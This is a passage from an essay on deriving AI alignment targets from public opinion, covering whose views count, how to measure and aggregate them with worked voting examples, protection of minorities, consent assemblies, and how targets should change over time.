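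Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell argue in *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019) that policymakers should treat public preferences as one input and test them against moral theories and principles. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, shows why preferences need testing. Participants tended to spare people of higher social status, but hardly anyone would want carmakers to program that preference into cars.

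Some pollsters also distinguish a policy's popularity from its merit. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a survey on 79 economic policies. The group argues that policymakers shouldn't abandon an unpopular policy if it matches the scale of the problem, though they should be honest about the lack of support.

Gabriel offers a different way of dealing with moral disagreement. He thinks developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and don't need to discover the true moral theory. Surveys can help identify candidate principles, but an answer someone gives in ten seconds is weak evidence of what they would endorse after thinking about it.

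### Whose views count?

A developer could count the preferences of its own staff, its users, a country's citizens or everyone the model affects, and each group would probably choose different rules. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns from its passengers. It will tend to drive fast, because the passengers save time while everyone else breathes the pollution. One study found that the way people program such cars can change their energy use per mile by 13%.

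Chatbots also affect people who don't use them. If a man asks for help writing about his former wife, he can rate the answer but she can't. The Semafor poll left out anyone not registered to vote in the United States, although people in many other countries use the same models. Most polls also leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations and animals can't answer polls, so someone must speak for them or decide that they don't count.

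Consulting the most affected people separately, and reporting their answers beside the public's, avoids having to decide how much extra weight their votes should get. When the question is whether to train AI models on novels, those people are novelists. They know more about the subject and have more to lose, which is a reason to give them more votes. But they also have a financial interest, much as developers do, and readers would bear some of the cost if licences made useful models more expensive.

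### How should developers measure people's views?

People's views are not fully consistent, so what researchers record depends on how they measure them. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Either behavior could be said to reflect her real values.

Privacy raises the same problem. A developer who relied on surveys would conclude that users want their chats kept out of training, while one who looked at users' settings might conclude that they don't mind. Both would say they were following the public. Choosing between surveys and settings is partly a moral decision, because it determines whether leaving a setting unchanged counts as agreement.

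Studies of people's preferences can produce very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ran from −6%, which values the future more than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Some of the variation came from what people were judging, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the studies' methods.

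One response is to measure what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an extremely capable AI work this out for humanity. Deliberative panels are a modest version of the same idea. But reflection can lead to conclusions most people wouldn't welcome. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Whoever runs the process also has to decide how long people should reflect, and whether they should do it alone or in groups.

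In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. This explains why a rating of two answers can be a poor guide to those values. They propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role. A good doctor, for example, doesn't just do what each patient prefers, and a medical chatbot could likewise follow standards of care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the people affected to agree on the standards, so somebody must still consult them to find out whether they do.

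### How should developers combine them?

Even if everyone agrees on who counts and how to measure their views, different ways of combining the same views can produce different winners. Suppose a country must choose between three rules for training on creative work: opt-in, a licence like the one proposed in India (owners are paid but can't refuse), and free training, which requires neither permission nor payment. The public's rankings, which are invented, look like this:

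| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Opt-in | Licence | Free training |
| 35% | Free training | Licence | Opt-in |
| 25% | Licence | Opt-in | Free training |

Opt-in has the most first choices and the licence has the fewest, but the licence would beat either of the other options in a direct contest. It would beat opt-in by 60 to 40, because the 35% whose first choice is free training would join the 25% whose first choice is the licence. It would beat free training by 65 to 35.

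| Way of combining the rankings | Winner |
|---|---|
| Count first choices | Opt-in, with 40% |
| Drop the option with the fewest first choices, then vote again | Opt-in, by 65 to 35 over free training |
| Compare each pair | Licence |
| Give 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second | Licence, with 125 points per 100 people (opt-in 105, free training 70) |

If the options were AI answers and people compared each pair equally often, a reward model trained on those comparisons would also rank the licence first. The standard formula would then rank options by their total share of wins, which gives the same order as the points.

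Free training can win as well, if strength of feeling counts. Suppose its supporters rate it 10 out of 10, the licence 1 and opt-in 0. The other groups care less. The 40% rate opt-in 10, the licence 8 and free training 6, and the 25% rate the licence 10, opt-in 9 and free training 8. Free training then has the highest average:

0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.9

Opt-in averages 6.25 and the licence 6.05. All three options have now won under a reasonable rule, though nobody has changed their ranking. Counting intensity also rewards people who exaggerate, and nobody can be sure that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Some people hold values they would never trade for anything, and Baum points out that if two such people disagree, a developer would find infinitely strong views on both sides.

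A pollster could also change the winner by changing the list of options, while still reporting every answer accurately. If the poll left out free training, its supporters would choose the licence, which would then beat opt-in by 60 to 40 on first choices.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule avoids every problem of this kind, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) dates modern research on group decisions from his theorem. With three or more options, no way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always do all of the following: give a consistent result, respect unanimous preferences, rank two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Comparing options in pairs, for instance, can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B,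 B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that every rule is equally bad or that public input is pointless. In the licensing example, pairwise comparison gives a clear answer. But the developer should choose and publish the rule before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever rule gives the answer it wants.

### What happens to minorities?

Averaging people's preferences can give a minority less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), using a method that describes each person's preferences as a list of weights and averages the lists.

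A simple case with two groups and two features, such as how cautious and how frank an answer is, shows why. Draw each group's weights as an arrow of the same length, and call the angle between the arrows θ. At 0° the groups have the same priorities, and at 180° they have opposite ones. If the minority's share of the population is *m*, the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's:

tan φ = m × sin θ / (1 − m + m × cos θ)

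If every kind of choice is equally common, the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. This share shrinks as the two groups disagree more. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when θ is 90°, but only about 13% when θ is 150°. Feffer and colleagues also found that if both groups exaggerate strategically, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

Minorities lose some votes in any democracy, but democracies also have constitutional rights and courts. A reward model has neither unless its developer adds them. Developers could offer several models instead of averaging, so that people who value autonomy and people who value caution could each choose one. But Mitic and colleagues prove that if there are few enough models, a developer generally can't give each person the best available fit and also keep the average mismatch equal across groups. A choice of models also doesn't help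 bystanders, such as the woman in a deepfake, who don't choose which model someone else uses.

Another option is to give minorities a limited veto. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to decide which options a society should accept, given how each person ranks the options and which ones they find acceptable. They propose that a group should be able to block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and ranks it low enough. The larger the group, the more options it can block. With four options, a group making up more than 25% of people can block one that all its members rank last. With three options, the group needs to be more than a third.

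In the licensing example, suppose each person finds only their last choice unacceptable. The 35% who favour free training can block opt-in, and the other 65% can block free training, which leaves only the licence.

Dong and colleagues tested such rules on 319 prompts from CoVal. In 50 cases, accepting every answer that at least half of people approved let through an answer that a minority could have blocked. In 52 cases, the veto alone let through an answer that fewer than half approved. A combined rule, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve, avoided both problems.

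For 175 of the prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody, so developers may often be able to find an answer that nobody rejects. But marking answers as unacceptable was optional, and the analysis counted unmarked answers as approved. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore be silence, which opt-out rules also count as consent.

### A majority's approval is not a person's permission

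No voting rule can replace individual consent. Suppose nine out of ten tenants vote to let a photographer into every flat in their building. The vote may show that most people consider the visits harmless or useful, but he still needs the tenth tenant's permission to enter her flat.

The licence in the example survives every challenge from a group, but it also lets companies train on the work of a painter who says no. Supporters could still argue that the benefits to society outweigh her wish to refuse, and that the fee compensates her, as British law provides compensation for broadcasts of recorded music. That argument is about when society may override someone's refusal. Saying that "the public consented" hides that she is being overridden.

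Individual permission has limits. The person who uploads a wedding photograph can't consent for the dozens of others in it, and if every guest had a veto, one objection could stop the rest from using a picture they value. Some rules about model behaviour also have to apply to everyone, because a person who asks for weapon instructions can't accept the risk on behalf of his neighbours. A collective decision makes most sense in these shared cases and least for something like a private diary, where asking the writer is easy and her refusal does others little harm.

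### Consent assemblies

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose consent assemblies for cases in which asking each person is impractical. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing how it wants to use people's data. The organisers, who would be independent of the company, would then follow these steps:

1. They invite a large random sample of the population. Existing citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people.
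2. From those who volunteer, they draw a panel by lot, usually of 30 to 200 people. The panel matches the population on traits such as age and gender, and perhaps on attitudes to privacy.
3. Members learn about the proposal from the company, independent experts and campaign groups.
4. They discuss it in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions, or reject it. A recommendation goes forward only if at least 75% of members agree.
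6. Individuals who dislike the result can opt out. A new assembly meets if the technology or the law changes.

Kyi and colleagues invented a case in which a start-up offers several platforms money for pictures their users have uploaded. The regulator holds a main assembly, which includes people who never used the platforms because they may appear in the pictures, and a separate one for women and racialised people. The main assembly refuses because, when users agreed to "sharing data with third parties", they couldn't have known about image generators. An expert on such assemblies reviewed the case for realism, but its outcome is fictional and doesn't predict what a real assembly would decide.

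Assemblies would address several weaknesses of both polls and consent forms. Members would have time to learn what training involves, and they could set conditions on what their data is used for and who receives it, which many people care about. They could also bargain with a company, which a single user can't do.

Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would reduce individual control, take time, and tempt companies to influence members. It also fits poorly with European law, which requires consent to be specific to each person's choice. They suggest that assemblies might instead recommend default settings that individuals could accept or change. A more basic weakness is that the right to opt out works only if people hear about the decision and the company can find their data. Someone in the background of a stranger's photo may never hear about it, and the difficulty of finding people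 was one reason for holding an assembly.

The 75% rule could also let a company win approval by asking repeatedly. Suppose 70% of the public would support a request after full discussion, and each assembly has 100 randomly chosen members. About 16% of assemblies would reach 75% by chance, so a company that asked four times would have about an even chance of at least one approval. Matching the panel to the population would reduce this random variation, while members influencing one another could increase it. A waiting period before a repeat request would help, as would a rule that pools the votes of successive assemblies.

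Members of the assembly have consented only for themselves. For everyone else, the assembly's approval is closer to a carefully made public decision, like a jury's verdict, and calling it "consent" may overstate what the process can provide. It is less of a problem if the assembly refuses, because people's data then stays where it was.

### Should the target change when norms change?

An alignment target based on a survey starts to age as soon as the researchers finish collecting answers. Tomašev and colleagues model what happens when a personal assistant learns its user's values and also influences them. After each period, the assistant updates its record of those values (M) towards the user's current ones (V):

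New M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

A higher λ means faster updating. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the user towards M with strength α, and experience pulls the user with strength *w* towards whatever values suit current conditions. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and random changes and the influence of friends are left out, these equations imply that the user will trail behind by:

Lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

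When the assistant has no influence, α is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is twice as long, and if λ falls to 0.02, it is six times as long. The lag is longest when the assistant influences people strongly and updates slowly. In the model, people also rely more on an assistant whose values match their own, and the user and the assistant can fall behind together, so the user may not notice the lag.

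This is a good argument for revising targets, but it relies on the model's assumption that some set of values is best for current conditions, so that catching up is always an improvement. Norms can also get worse, and a target that followed every change would have adopted the public's views during moral panics and waves of prejudice. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

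Aligning AI models to public opinion also risks circularity. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI model shifted people's views on policy. If models shape opinions and developers then train new models on those opinions, later surveys will partly measure the influence of earlier models. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people might deliberately change a society's combined values to change the AI systems that follow them. In the extreme, they could alter who belongs to the society, through policies on births or even genocide.

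Developers could revise a model's style or default settings fairly often, after surveys with the same wording show a lasting change in opinion. But they should not weaken a protection for a minority only because fewer people now support it.

### What role could a survey have?

Survey results can matter without deciding everything. The table shows four roles they could play, from most to least powerful.

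| Role | Effect on the developer | What the data must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | It must do what the result says | A fair chance for everyone with standing to take part, exact options, and a counting rule fixed in advance |
| Constraint | It may choose freely but must not cross a line | Large majorities across several wordings and dates, with separate results for the people most affected |
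| Default setting | It starts with what the survey supports, and users can change it | What people want when they are informed, how many will find the setting, and how bad each kind of mistake is |
| Warning sign | It must investigate and explain its decision | Credible evidence of a problem, even from a small or unrepresentative group |

Treating public opinion as a binding vote requires the strongest data, and ordinary polls fall well short. If 51% of 1,000 respondents choose an option, sampling error alone could mean that most of the public prefers the other side. The respondents also didn't know they were deciding anything, and may have answered more casually than they would vote. A real vote would fix those problems but would still need limits to protect minorities and individual rights.

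When public opinion is used to justify a constraint on AI models, it matters more that the majority is large and stable than what its exact percentage is. A ban on making sexual images of people without their consent is a strong candidate, because the public overwhelmingly rejects such images and there is an independent moral argument against them. Surveys provide better support for prohibitions of this kind than for removing protections, since exposing a small group to harm would not become acceptable because a large majority favoured it.

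Choosing a default requires information about behaviour as well as opinion. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are happy for a company to train on their chats and 400 are not, but only one in ten of those with the wrong setting ever changes it. If training is on by default, the company will use 360 people's chats against their wishes. If it is off, 540 people who would have shared their chats won't. The default that suits the majority leaves fewer people with the wrong setting. But using a conversation against someone's wishes is arguably worse than missing one they would have shared, and if it is more than 1.5 times as bad, training should be off by default. A survey can help estimate the 360 and the 540, but someone still has to make a moral judgement about how much worse one mistake is, and defend it.

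Convenience surveys, interviews and consultations can help reveal problems. The people who told the British government that artists could hardly opt out every copy of their work had identified a real fault, whether or not most of the public shares their concern, and a national poll could easily miss it. To find such problems, a developer should ask open questions of people from the groups most likely to suffer from a decision, then publish what it changed in response and what it left unchanged.
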